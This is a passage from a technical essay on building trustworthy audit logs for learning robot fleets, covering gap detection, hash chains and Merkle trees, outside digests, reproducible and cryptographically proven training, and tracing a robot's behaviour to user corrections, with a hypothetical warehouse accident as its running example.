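Recorders usually collect entries in memory and write them to disk in batches. *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree Go1* (Smitterberg and Chen, 2026) presents a logger that writes a four-legged robot's data to disk about every ten seconds. If the computer running a logger like this loses power as the robot falls, the record of the seconds before the fall may be lost.

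In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a server that decides whether AI agents may use a tool and must save each decision to disk before it answers. Shaw ran it 70 times with crashes, network failures, full disks and other faults, and the log contained every decision that a client received. When the database instead confirmed entries before they reached the disk, crashes in five runs lost seven decisions, and the hash-chain checks did not detect the loss.

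Saving each log entry to disk before the robot acts is slow. On Shaw's laptop, the log for one customer could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second while finishing 99% of them within half a second. The A1 chooses a movement 100 times a second, so it can't wait for the disk each time. But a robot that gets three updates a day can wait half a second before each one. An operator could therefore require a saved entry before any lasting change and let fast estimates pass through memory without waiting for the disk.

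The operator also has to decide what happens if the log entry cannot be saved. Shaw's system can either refuse the action or allow it and leave a gap marker, a record that the action went ahead without the usual decision. Refusing a routine update does little harm, because the robot can keep working with its old weights. In an emergency rollback, waiting for the log could prolong the danger, so a gap marker is the better choice.

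An entry saved in advance may describe something that never happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests received no answer although the log contained a decision for each. Similarly, a robot could lose power after logging a switch to a new policy but before loading the weights, so it needs to add a second entry, with the hash, once the new policy is running.

### Robots that go offline and clocks that disagree

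SOP's message queue retries failed deliveries, and its cloud storage accepts either a whole episode or nothing, so a broken connection doesn't leave a partial episode in storage. Robots could send log entries the same way, although an entry would still be lost if the robot's disk failed before the robot reconnected.

A record will be incomplete if the server closes it before every robot has reported. The server closed the record of the 14:00 update at 14:30, so if robot 5 had been out of range until 15:00, its switch time would have been missing. The server should enter "no report yet" for such a robot and append the time later.

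Robots in a fleet may also run different policy versions at the same time. At 14:10, for example, robot 5 still had P-211. Miahi and Belilovsky use the term "off-policy delay" for the number of training steps between the weights that produced an episode and the newest weights. If each episode's record includes the hash of the policy that produced it, an auditor doesn't have to infer the version from the time.

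Clocks on different machines disagree, which makes it hard to put their log entries in order. If each clock may be wrong by up to δ seconds, an auditor can order entries from two machines only when their timestamps differ by more than 2δ. If robot 7 switched to new weights at 14:02 and struck a worker at 14:40, an error of 20 seconds doesn't matter. In a fleet that gets new weights every 30 seconds, the same error could lead an auditor to match an episode to the wrong version. Operators can synchronize the clocks and log the corrections. Entries can also refer to earlier ones by identifier, which establishes their order without a clock.

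Even an accurate timestamp may refer to the wrong moment. Smitterberg and Chen's logger records when the laptop detected a data packet, not when the robot produced it. According to ROS 2's guide, *Rosbag2*, recordings play back in the order messages arrived unless the user chooses the order in which programs sent them. By default, a message that arrived late can therefore appear to follow events that it preceded.

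### Components that change without notice

Some of the software that controls a robot belongs to other companies. A camera maker may change the automatic exposure in a firmware update, or a robot may rely on a language model that runs on a provider's servers. In both cases, the robot can act differently even though none of the operator's files have changed.

The choice of model can greatly affect a robot's performance. Cheng and colleagues tested their navigation system in simulation with two commercial models writing the robot's programs, before the system had learned anything from earlier runs. On one set of 100 tasks, it succeeded 72% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5 and 88% with GPT-6 Astra. An unannounced update from a provider would usually change performance less than that, but the operator's log would have no entry for it.

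Such updates seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token, roughly a word or part of one, and the probabilities behind it. The checks revealed 37 suspected changes on 29 services from seven providers. The researchers had no independent confirmation of these. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details, but one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

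An operator can run similar checks, but the method compares 24 hourly samples with the next 24, so a full comparison takes a day of samples after the change. A robot may finish its shift before anyone notices the change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for cheaper tests that need no access to the model's internals. The operator can also log the model name that the service reports and ask the provider to announce changes in advance. To detect changes in a camera, the operator could photograph the same target every morning.

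### Slow changes before an incident

Recording only around incidents saves a lot of space. In rosbag2's snapshot mode, the recorder keeps recent messages in memory and writes them to disk only when a person or program triggers it. One example in the rosbag2 guide keeps the last ten seconds, up to 50 megabytes, but raw video from three cameras would reach that limit in 0.6 seconds.

Suppose the warehouse robots had reached two millimeters deeper after every update for 20 working days. After 60 updates, they would be reaching 12 centimeters too deep, but no single placement would have looked unusual enough to trigger a snapshot. The 14:40 snapshot would show the 12-centimeter error but not when the change began.

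A snapshot may also lack information that a program sent only once, at start-up, such as a map or the position of a camera on the robot. In April 2026, rosbag2 gained an option to repeat such messages in each new file, according to ROS 2's *Changelog for package rosbag2_transport* (2026).

The best way to detect slow drift is probably to keep a short summary of every placement, with the policy version and the deepest reach. At 200 bytes each, the summaries for 4,800 placements a day take up about one megabyte. They reveal drift only in quantities that someone thought to measure, so the operator should also keep full recordings of a random sample of placements. Unlike recordings of incidents, these would show what the robots normally do. Recording one placement in a hundred would produce 48 one-minute recordings a day, or about 240 gigabytes of raw video.

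### How to detect a gap

If each robot numbers its log entries, a reader can easily see that entry 402 is missing between 401 and 403. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for logging AI agents, numbers the entries on each monitored channel separately, so omissions are visible only on those channels.

Smitterberg and Chen's first 51 recordings lacked such numbers. In two of them, the data stopped for 10.5 and 49.4 seconds, and the team could not tell whether the network, the robot or the laptop had caused it. Their current logger saves counts of received packets and transmission errors. The team also had to measure how often the robot normally sends data, about 50 times a second, because the manufacturer's documentation doesn't state it.

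Sequence numbers alone cannot be used to tell how many entries are missing after the last one that arrived. Theodoro simulated this problem with records of AI agents' actions, estimating how many were missing from the end based on the gaps between the surviving numbers. The estimated range contained the true total in 94% of trials when records disappeared independently, but in none when they disappeared in blocks of twelve. A robot that loses its wireless connection will tend to lose entries in blocks. The range also almost always missed the true total when 5% of actions took a route that did not number them.

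Heartbeats help auditors detect when the end of a log is missing. A heartbeat is a short message that the robot sends at fixed intervals, perhaps every minute, with the number of its latest entry. If the heartbeats stop, the robot, the network or the logging program has a problem. Heartbeats would also make rosbag2's loss reports easier to interpret. Those reports list only topics that have lost messages, so without a heartbeat, an auditor who sees no losses can't tell whether the recording is complete or the reporting program has crashed.

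Sequence numbers and heartbeats both depend on software detecting the event, but comparing hashes reveals a changed policy even if no software detected the change. The server requests the hash of the policy the robot is running and compares it with the hash of the last logged version. The comparison also has to include notes, skill code, calibration and settings, since these can change while the hash of the weights stays the same.

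Comparing stored files can also help estimate how many events are missing. Suppose a week's log contains 30 edits to the robots' notes. Comparing the files from before and after the week reveals 24 edits, of which 20 are in the log. The log recorded five sixths of the edits visible in the files. If it recorded the same share of all edits, there were 36 in total. The two sources together contain 34, so about two are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

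Theodoro tested a version of it on AI agents' actions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system. The estimated range contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. Another 23 runs had data problems, and if they count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the 90% target Theodoro had set in advance. Without the record of the final state, the range contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs.

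The method can also fail without warning when both sources tend to miss the same events. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The range then contained the true count in only 19% of trials, yet it was almost as narrow as before. For a robot fleet, the estimate is better used as a reason to search for missing entries than as proof that few exist.

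### A missed update on robot 7

Suppose the log has no entry for robot 7's switch to P-212 at 14:02:18. Whether anyone could detect the gap depends on how the entry went missing. The first four rows of the table list possible causes, and the last two list other changes that could affect a robot. The last column assumes that a check runs while the change is in effect.

| What happened | Sequence numbers | Heartbeats with the latest entry number | Hash of all stored state |
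|---|---|---|---|
| The network lost the entry, but later ones arrived | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The logging program crashed at 14:01 | Missed | Detected | Detected, if another program runs the check |
| A technician loaded P-212 from a USB drive | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| A program loaded P-212 without an entry and restored P-211 before the next check | Missed | Missed | Missed |
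| A provider changed a cloud model | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A load estimate was wrong for half a second | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The timing of the hash check matters more than it appears to from the table. If the server checks on the hour, it finds P-211 on robot 7 at 14:00. The robot is off by 15:00, and on Friday morning it downloads the weights from the 17:00 update, P-213. No check finds P-212, so the log goes straight from P-211 to P-213. A reader could take this for a harmless gap, since a robot that is charging or busy may skip a version.

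A check at every emergency stop, or at start-up before any download, would have found P-212. Hashing several gigabytes before each one-minute placement might slow the robot down. It would be better for the program that loads weights into memory to hash them on each load and attach the hash to every episode that follows. This also covers the USB drive and the policy that someone loaded and then removed, provided the robot has no other way to load weights.

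Changes to the cloud model and the load estimate would still go unrecorded. Regular test queries might reveal a change to the cloud model within about a day, and a detailed recording from the seconds before the accident could preserve the load estimate. If someone knocked robot 7's camera during lunch, none of the three methods would detect it, because no stored value would change. An investigator would have to compare camera images from before and after lunch.

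## How an auditor can check that a log is true

Suppose every entry about the 14:00 update reached the log. After the accident, the operator has a reason to alter the log in its own favor. Record U-212 has "not measured" for how far the arm reached past the shelf edge, and someone with access to the server could change that to "none". The record could also have been false from the start, if the server trained P-212 on episodes missing from the record.

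These two problems need different checks. An auditor can detect the later edit by comparing a few hashes, but only if someone outside the company kept one. The auditor has to repeat the training or obtain a mathematical proof of it to find out whether the logged training really produced P-212, and both take far more computation.

### Hash chains

For Thursday's three updates, with H as the hash formula, the logging program computes this chain:

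h₁ = H(U-211)

h₂ = H(U-212, h₁)

h₃ = H(U-213, h₂)

If someone edits U-212, its contents no longer match h₂. If they also replace h₂, then h₃ no longer matches, because the program computed h₃ from the old h₂. Deleting U-212 or swapping it with a neighbor breaks the chain in the same way. The program has to write every record in a fixed format, because the same fields in a different order would produce a different hash and a false alarm.

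*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) tested such a chain on 103 simulated trajectories of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The software logged 50 moments from each trajectory. In each log, Li separately changed one record, deleted one from the middle, swapped two neighbors and duplicated one. The software detected all 412 corruptions, and the chained logs needed 1.72% more storage than plain logs with the same contents. The software for the plain logs detected none, but it was a weak baseline because it checked only whether the file was readable.

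Adding 500 records to the log one at a time took 52 seconds, because the software rechecks the whole chain before each addition. That comes to about 125,000 record checks, and the number grows with the square of the log's length. The delay would hardly matter for the warehouse's three update records a day. But if the warehouse also logged its 4,800 daily placements this way, writing the first ten days of entries would take more than five days. Li suggests checking from a saved point or adding records in batches.

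### Merkle trees

To check one record in a chain, an auditor may have to go through thousands of others. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight records, the program computes eight hashes, combines them into four, then two, then one, called the root. To prove that U-212 is the second of the eight, the operator supplies the record and three other hashes: its neighbor's (h₁), the next pair's (h₃₄) and the other half's (h₅₆₇₈). The auditor hashes U-212 to get h₂, computes

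H(H(H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄), h₅₆₇₈)

and compares the result with the root. These three hashes are an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and therefore one hash to the proof, so a log of n records needs about log₂ n hashes. Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, measured proofs of 14 hashes, or about one kilobyte, for a log of 10,000 entries. A million entries would need 20. They used artificial logs on a workstation, so their speeds may not carry over to a robot's computer.

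Inclusion proofs also limit what an operator has to disclose. An auditor can confirm one worker's correction without receiving the records of the other ten workers.

### Why someone else has to hold a digest

An operator who controls the whole log can edit U-212, recompute h₂ and h₃, and hand over a chain in which everything matches. This takes little time, because rewriting records requires much the same calculations as checking them, and Li's software checked 500 records in about 0.14 seconds. The operator can rebuild a Merkle tree just as easily.

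The remedy is to give someone else the latest hash or root, called a digest, before anyone has a reason to change the log. The server closed U-212 at 14:30, ten minutes before the accident. If it had sent h₂ to the operator's insurer at once, the log would no longer match h₂ after any later change to U-212 or an earlier record. The digest is 32 bytes long, and the insurer can't read the log from it. A digest also reveals missing records at the end of the log, which a chain alone does not. If the insurer holds h₃ and the log stops at U-212, the operator has removed a record. Records written since the last digest remain unprotected, so the operator should send a new one after every update.

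A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote a record. The writer signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But the operator can sign a revised record with the same key. To guard against this, an outside timestamping service signs the record's digest together with the time the digest arrived. On Friday, the operator could still write and sign a new version of U-212, but could not get a Thursday timestamp for it unless the service cooperated.

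Some disputes involve companies that never agreed on a service to trust. For these, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, publish digests on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. Their software logs the actions of AI agents and builds a Merkle tree for each batch of 100. It then combines the new tree's root Mₜ with the previous digest:

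Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

If the operator removes a whole batch, the next digest is no longer consistent with the one before it. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about a quarter of a cent per digest. They consider ordinary hash chains on write-once storage good enough for internal audits. Two companies that already agree on an auditor may find a timestamping service simpler and cheaper, and the warehouse and its insurer are probably in that position.

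### A scheme for small devices

*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) presents a log for devices with little storage and unreliable connections. Li's software leaves it to the user to keep digests elsewhere, whereas this scheme relies on a trusted outside party, the notary. For each entry, the device computes a hash of the entry and sends it to the notary with a timestamp. It also computes a second hash that extends a running chain, and overwrites the old chain value. An intruder who takes over the device can't alter earlier entries still waiting to be sent, because the values needed to rebuild the chain are gone.

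Every hour, the notary builds a tree from the hashes it has received and publishes its root. It divides the hour into 4,096 parts of just under a second and keeps 16 secret bits for each part. If the device's log later fails to match the root, these bits reveal roughly when the altered entries were written. The notary stores about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, however many entries there are. It can also issue a receipt for an entry, so a second machine that worked with the robot could prove the robot had logged their exchange even if someone erased the log.

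The scheme suits robots that lose their connection, and the notary never sees the log entries. Koisser and Sadeghi suggest the manufacturer or a regulator as the notary, but the manufacturer would be a poor choice if its own software might have caused an accident.

None of these methods shows that anyone recorded an event honestly, or recorded it at all. If the test software had entered "reach past the shelf edge: none" at 13:20 without measuring anything, the false entry would have received a valid hash, a place in the tree and a genuine timestamp. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that new entries may be false after an intruder takes over the computer.

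### Repeating the training

Even if U-212 is intact, it contains only the operator's account of how P-212 was produced. An auditor can test that account by loading the parent version P-211 and rerunning the 1,500 steps with the same code, seeds and settings, using the 96,000 logged draws in the same order. If the resulting file has the hash 5fd2…18ac, the listed data produced P-212.

Many training programs keep running averages for every weight, which affect the size of the next adjustment. The sample record, U-212, doesn't list these averages, so the auditor's rerun can match only if the server resets them at the start of each run. Otherwise the operator has to archive them with the checkpoint.

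A match also doesn't prove that the data is genuine. If someone invented Tuesday's correction to robot 3, a rerun that includes it will still reproduce P-212 exactly.

### Why the same inputs can produce different weights

An honest operator can fail this test because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

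Training involves a great many such sums. A graphics processor splits each one among thousands of parallel units, and different processor models combine the parts in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other reasons why results differ between hardware. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Random-number generators on different hardware can also produce different sequences from the same seed.

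Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow. Even if they stay small, the hashes won't match. Most training software has a deterministic mode that gives identical results on the same machine with the same software, but not necessarily on another type of processor. An auditor could therefore rerun U-212 on the operator's own server, but would then have to trust that server.

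### Accepting a close match

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for developers to prove that they trained a model that someone else claims to own. The developer saves checkpoints during training, along with the order of the data and the settings. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for each and accepts the result if it differs only slightly from the next saved checkpoint.

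Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned the idea to a question closer to the warehouse's: which data produced these weights? They call a protocol that answers it a proof-of-training-data. For an interval that starts from weights W₀, let W be the next logged checkpoint and Ŵ the verifier's result. The error is

‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖),

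where ‖ ‖ measures the distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved 100 units from the start and ended one unit apart, the error is 1%.

Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less computing because it needs no retraining. A model usually does especially well on examples it has just seen, so its loss on them drops at the next checkpoint relative to its loss on unseen examples. If the drop is missing, the developer may not have used those examples. The developer also has to fix the random seed and data order in advance, so that it can't search for a convenient combination afterward. In experiments with language models, the checks took as little as 1.3% of the computing used for the original training. A false account of the training can sometimes pass such checks, and checking a small sample will usually miss a change to a few examples, so a pass supports the developer's account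 but doesn't prove it.

### Training that repeats exactly

An exact match would be much more useful to robot 7's investigators, because the accident may depend on a single correction. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that performs every addition in a fixed order on all supported hardware. Training a language model with about one billion weights took around 60% longer with RepOps.

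They also reduced the work needed to settle a dispute. Suppose the operator and an independent laboratory both run U-212's 1,500 steps and get different weights. Each saves a checkpoint every 75 steps, and a referee compares the hashes to find the first interval where they differ. Both sides repeat only that interval, with more frequent checkpoints, until the referee finds the first step that differs. The referee then finds the first operation that differs within that step, such as one matrix multiplication, and computes it to see which side was wrong. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, each side repeats less than 6% of its training. The method gives the correct answer if at least one side is honest, but someone has to pay for the second full run.

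Donaghy and colleagues used a later version of RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 48 graphics processors for about four weeks. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 training steps and hashes for individual steps. Anyone can repeat one of the 80,957 steps on a single consumer graphics card or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the same result.

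This made training about five times slower than with standard optimized software, and hashing the model added around six seconds to every step. The two projects used different processors and comparison software, so the 60% and the factor of five are hard to compare. At the slower speed, the warehouse's 100-minute training run would take more than eight hours on the same hardware, which is too long for three updates a day. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, so an auditor who relies on it has to trust Gensyn, the company that makes it.

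An auditor can save effort by checking randomly chosen steps, if the operator keeps what is needed to restart at each one. Suppose the operator falsified 75 of the 1,500 steps. A check of 100 random steps would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing them all. If the operator falsified only one step, the same check would miss it about 93% of the time.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

Operators may refuse to hand over their weights and videos. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The operator first sends a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and weights without disclosing them. Software then rewrites the calculation as a huge set of equations and produces a proof that the committed numbers satisfy them all. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes such a proof for a log's central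 claim, that training happened as recorded. The proof fails if the operator swaps in a forbidden example, changes a setting, or skips or reorders a training step.

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced proofs of training for small adapters on language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, a range that includes many VLAs. On one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, proving one training step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds, and preparing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. An auditor could check the proof in less than four seconds. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, producing the proof takes about a thousand times as long as the training step.

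At 122 seconds per step, proving U-212's 1,500 steps would take 51 hours, even without the commitments and with only one example per step. But the server used 64 frames per step and trained much more than a small adapter. Proofs of full training are even slower relative to the model's size. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that needed about 15 minutes per step for a fairly small image-recognition network.

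Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving how a finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The auditor chooses the test data only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves the model's score. Their prototype took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the main operations on a 512-token text, not a complete proof.

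If someone adapted the method to robot policies, the operator could prove how P-212 responds to camera images of the shelf without handing over its weights. Investigators would learn whether P-212 reaches too far, but not which training episodes caused it to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a compromise called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to the training data and weights, proves once that training on that data produced those weights, and answers auditors' questions about them later. The proof of training still takes a lot of computation, but auditors don't have to decide in advance what to ask.

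### What each check assumes

Even a perfect proof of training only identifies a file by its hash. It doesn't show that robot 7 was running that file at 14:40. The program that loads the weights also reports their hash, so a faulty or altered program could report P-212 while running something else. A technician can remove the disk and hash the file on another computer, but this shows what the robot had stored, not what was in its memory. Some processors have a protected area that can sign a statement about the program running inside it. Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and its design.

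| Check | Assumption about the operator | Assumption about the robot's hardware | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree with an outside digest | Wrote true entries and sent the digest before having a reason to change them | Sensors and logging program worked correctly | The records or an inclusion proof, and the outside digest |
| Rerun with a tolerance | Did not forge a convincing account of the training | Robot ran the version it reported | Data, checkpoints, code and seeds; some computing |
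| Exact rerun | Used reproducible software and kept all the inputs; need not be honest about the training | The same | All inputs and enough computing to repeat the run or a sample of steps |
| Two runs with a referee | Honest, unless the other party is | The same | Hashes from both runs and the inputs to one disputed operation |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Can afford the proof; need not be honest about the training | The same | The commitments and the proof, without the weights or videos |

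For the warehouse, sending a digest to the insurer after every update would cost almost nothing. The operator could also let an auditor choose one past update a week and repeat it in deterministic mode on a separate machine of the same type, which would take about 100 minutes. With 15 updates in a five-day week, the auditor would have only a one in fifteen chance of picking a single false record. But an operator who regularly falsified records would probably be caught within a few months, and after an accident the auditor could choose the suspect update.

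## What a log can and cannot tell an auditor

Suppose the log is complete and unaltered, and the auditor repeats the training for the 14:00 update and gets the logged hash. The auditor now knows how the server made P-212, but not why robot 7 reached past the shelf edge. An accurate log is enough to answer some questions about an accident. Others require experiments that the log makes possible, and a few could be answered only if the past week happened again.

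### Five questions, from easiest to hardest

| Question | Evidence it takes | Is the log enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Which version acted? | Hash of the loaded weights, attached to the episode, and versions of all other stored state | Yes |
| What changed beforehand? | Entries for every lasting change, and images of the surroundings | For stored state, yes; for a moved shelf, no |
| Whose data did training use? | The draws behind this version and all its ancestors | Yes |
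| What caused the movement? | Repeated trials that change one thing at a time | No, but it tells investigators what to test |
| What would the robot have done if a given person had never corrected it? | The whole deployment again, without that person | No; replaying the log sometimes comes close |

Training for P-212 started from P-211, which started from P-210, so P-212 also depends on what the earlier versions learned. Even a full list of the data used to train all these versions would identify only the people who could have influenced the robot. Worker W-04's correction made up 0.4% of the training draws for P-212, but that share doesn't measure how much the correction changed the arm's behavior.

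Accident investigators use a counterfactual test to establish causes. The 2020 framework by Winfield and colleagues takes its test from why-because analysis, a method for accidents with many contributing factors. Under this test, one event is a causal factor in another if the second would not have happened without the first. Investigators draw the factors as a graph, which also includes things that should have happened but didn't. For the fictional woman who fell at home, the graph has separate branches for her fall, which the robot did not cause, and for the robot's failure to raise the alarm. Working sensors alone would not have prevented that failure, because the connection to the home hub was also lost.

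An investigator can often apply this test to a broken connection by reasoning. But nobody can work out that way what a network with billions of weights would do without one correction, so someone has to run the network without it.

The last question in the table is about the counterfactual policy, the one the robot would have had if a given person or piece of data had never been involved. An investigator finds a cause by changing one thing about the robot as it was at 14:40, but to find a counterfactual policy they have to change the robot's history, including how other people reacted to what it did.

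Investigators may not have the access to go this far. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. Someone with the weights, training data and training software can test whether particular data produced a behavior. Someone with only logs and deployment records can reconstruct events and give probable causes. An outsider with only inputs and outputs must study a substitute model and can report the results only with low confidence. A regulator who received only the log for robot 7 could answer the first three questions but would need the checkpoints and a robot for the other two.

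### What recorders added to witness testimony

The RoboTIPS project staged accidents to find out how investigators would use a recorder. In April 2022 a volunteer played an injured resident lying on a kitchen floor while a Pepper robot wandered about. Two investigators, who didn't know the scenario, inspected the scene, read the recorder data and interviewed five witnesses. The testimony was "not always reliable", according to Alan Winfield's blog, but the investigators correctly worked out the robot's role by comparing the testimony with the data.

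RoboTIPS (2025) reports the same result for a full run with Pepper that July. In a 2023 case, a girl had become attached to a robot dog before a software virus changed its behavior. The team staged only the investigation, and the investigators used testimony and recorder data to find the cause of the dog's misbehavior. This case is closest to robot 7 because the dog's behavior changed along with its software.

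The 2024 exoskeleton case, a staged scenario, shows most clearly what a recorder adds. Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the exoskeleton, got into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul kept lifting boxes alone, and one fell on his face. He said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, while his manager thought he had been too upset to control it properly. The recorder data supported Paul, since every value dropped to zero when he fell. The organizers had in fact cut the power.

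The recorder was less useful for investigating the scuffle. Mike said Paul had pushed him on purpose, and Paul denied it. The recorder showed no arm movement at that time, which supported Paul's account, but a fault had kept the muscle sensor readings out of the recorder. The investigators therefore had low confidence in their account of the scuffle and high confidence in their account of the power loss.

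Winfield and colleagues call the evidence of power loss unambiguous, but a broken recorder could also have produced the zeros in the log. The team discussed this in the debriefing and concluded that the recorder needed a heartbeat. The investigators also wished they had read the data before the interviews, so that they could have asked better questions. But they warned that data logs can be persuasive and still mislead, because they record only part of what happened.

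These exercises suggest that a recorder can settle some disputes between witnesses. They don't measure how much it helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without a recorder. None of the scenarios depended on something a robot had learned from people.

### Tracing behavior to training data

The most direct way to find out what a demonstration contributed is to train the policy again without it. With thousands of demonstrations that would take far too long, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the effect from a single trained policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted them to robots. For a demonstration ξ, the influence on performance is

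Ψ(ξ) = −∇J(π)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ; π),

where J is the policy's average score (1 for a success, −1 for a failure), ℓ is the training loss on the demonstration and H describes how the total loss curves around the current weights. ∇ stands for the direction in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. A positive Ψ means that giving the demonstration more weight in training should improve the robot.

Nobody can compute J directly, so the team runs the robot repeatedly. For every action the robot takes, the software estimates how much each demonstration made that action more likely. It then adds the estimates from successful runs and subtracts those from failed ones.

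In one test on a real arm, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up first. Researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The policy slid the bin in every trial and never succeeded. New policies trained on data chosen using the influence scores succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

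In another test, a misleading pattern in the data had taught a robot to pull books out horizontally in front of a white background, even when a second book lay on top. It succeeded 44% of the time. An older method, which compares failed runs with successful ones, attributed the failures to the stacked book. CUPID traced them to demonstrations of horizontal pulling with a white background, and a policy trained on rebalanced data succeeded 84% of the time. Each of these figures comes from 25 trials, so they are rough, but both gains are large.

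An auditor could adapt the method to robot 7 by scoring each run on whether the arm passed the shelf edge. The ranking would identify corrections that deserve a closer look, but it would be weaker evidence about any single correction because the method ignores how demonstrations interact. The formula also assumes that training settled at the lowest loss on one fixed dataset, whereas P-212 came from a chain of short training runs on changing data. Agia and colleagues estimate that applying the method to a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy.

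For reinforcement learning the problem is harder, because each update also changes what data the robot collects next. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed the effect of single training samples over several rounds. In a simulated moon landing, some samples looked harmful when judged by the next update alone but helped in the long run. Their method carries a sample's effect forward through the later updates. They tested it on two simulated walking robots by retraining without groups of samples. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. A simpler method reached 0.06 and 0.14.

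Including the effect on later data barely changed these scores. That may be because the comparison covered only two rounds of training and no people were reacting to the robot.

### A robot that never met one of its users

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied people who do react to the robot. They used simulated robots and scripted users (programs with fixed preferences) so they could rerun a whole deployment with one user left out.

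In the first of two tasks, a robot carries an object through a low or a high gap in a wall and puts it down in a goal area. In the second, an arm with three joints lifts an object over a block and onto a shelf. Users disagree about which gap to use in the first task and which way the elbow should point in the second. In both tasks, they also disagree about where to put the object and how fast to move.

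The robot starts with a policy trained on 200 demonstrations. Three users then take turns, with four sessions each. In each session, one user watches ten episodes and corrects whatever they dislike. The policy then trains for 200 steps. Half of each batch comes from the new corrections, a quarter from the replay buffer and a quarter from the original demonstrations.

After every session, the software records who corrected the robot and when, the corrections, what the robot was about to do at each correction, the random seed, the number of training steps, and the checkpoint from before the update. Repeating the logged updates in order reproduces the deployed policy exactly.

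Pathak and Krishna get the counterfactual policy π₋ᵤ for user u by rerunning the deployment without u's sessions, keeping the random numbers for the other sessions the same. The remaining users now watch a robot that has learned without u, so they may step in at different moments. Training on everyone's recorded corrections except u's can therefore produce a different policy.

The difference between two policies is measured as the average difference between their actions in the same 1,000 situations. Because training is partly random, reruns of the same counterfactual deployment with new seeds also differ a little. The average of these differences is the noise floor, and a removal method that gets within one noise floor of π₋ᵤ has done as well as could be expected.

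### When users take over

Some of the scripted users take full control when they dislike what the robot is doing and finish the episode themselves. To remove such a user's influence, an operator might delete their corrections and train once on everyone else's, mixed together. In the delivery task, this one-pass retraining produced a policy 1.30 noise floors from the counterfactual policy.

Replay uses the same corrections but keeps their order. It goes back to the checkpoint from before the user's first session and repeats the remaining sessions one after another, with the logged seeds. It ended 0.91 noise floors from the counterfactual policy in the delivery task and 0.90 in the arm task, as close as training noise allows. (For replay, the floor includes only the noise that arises after the removed user's first session.)

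Most of the error from one-pass retraining remains even when the other users have not reacted to a robot that the removed user shaped. Pathak and Krishna had every user correct the original robot, before it had learned from any of them, so that no one's corrections could depend on anyone else's. The error was still 1.30 times the noise floor in the delivery task, and it fell by 26% in the arm task.

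The main problem was losing the order of the sessions. Replaying the same sessions in shuffled order moved the result 0.44 noise floors farther away. One-pass retraining also favored whichever user came first in each round, and when the team reversed the order, it favored a different user. The log entry "retrained without W-04" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the training order.

These distances are all small. The deployed policy, which still had the removed user's influence, was only 1.0 to 1.75 noise floors from the counterfactual policy. The conclusions are based on paired comparisons over 20 seeds and a separate measure of the robot's habits. By that measure, replay left almost exactly as much of the removed user's preferences in the robot's policy as the counterfactual policy had.

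### When users only nudge

Other scripted users push the robot's movement partway toward what they want. The log then records a blend:

a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_user

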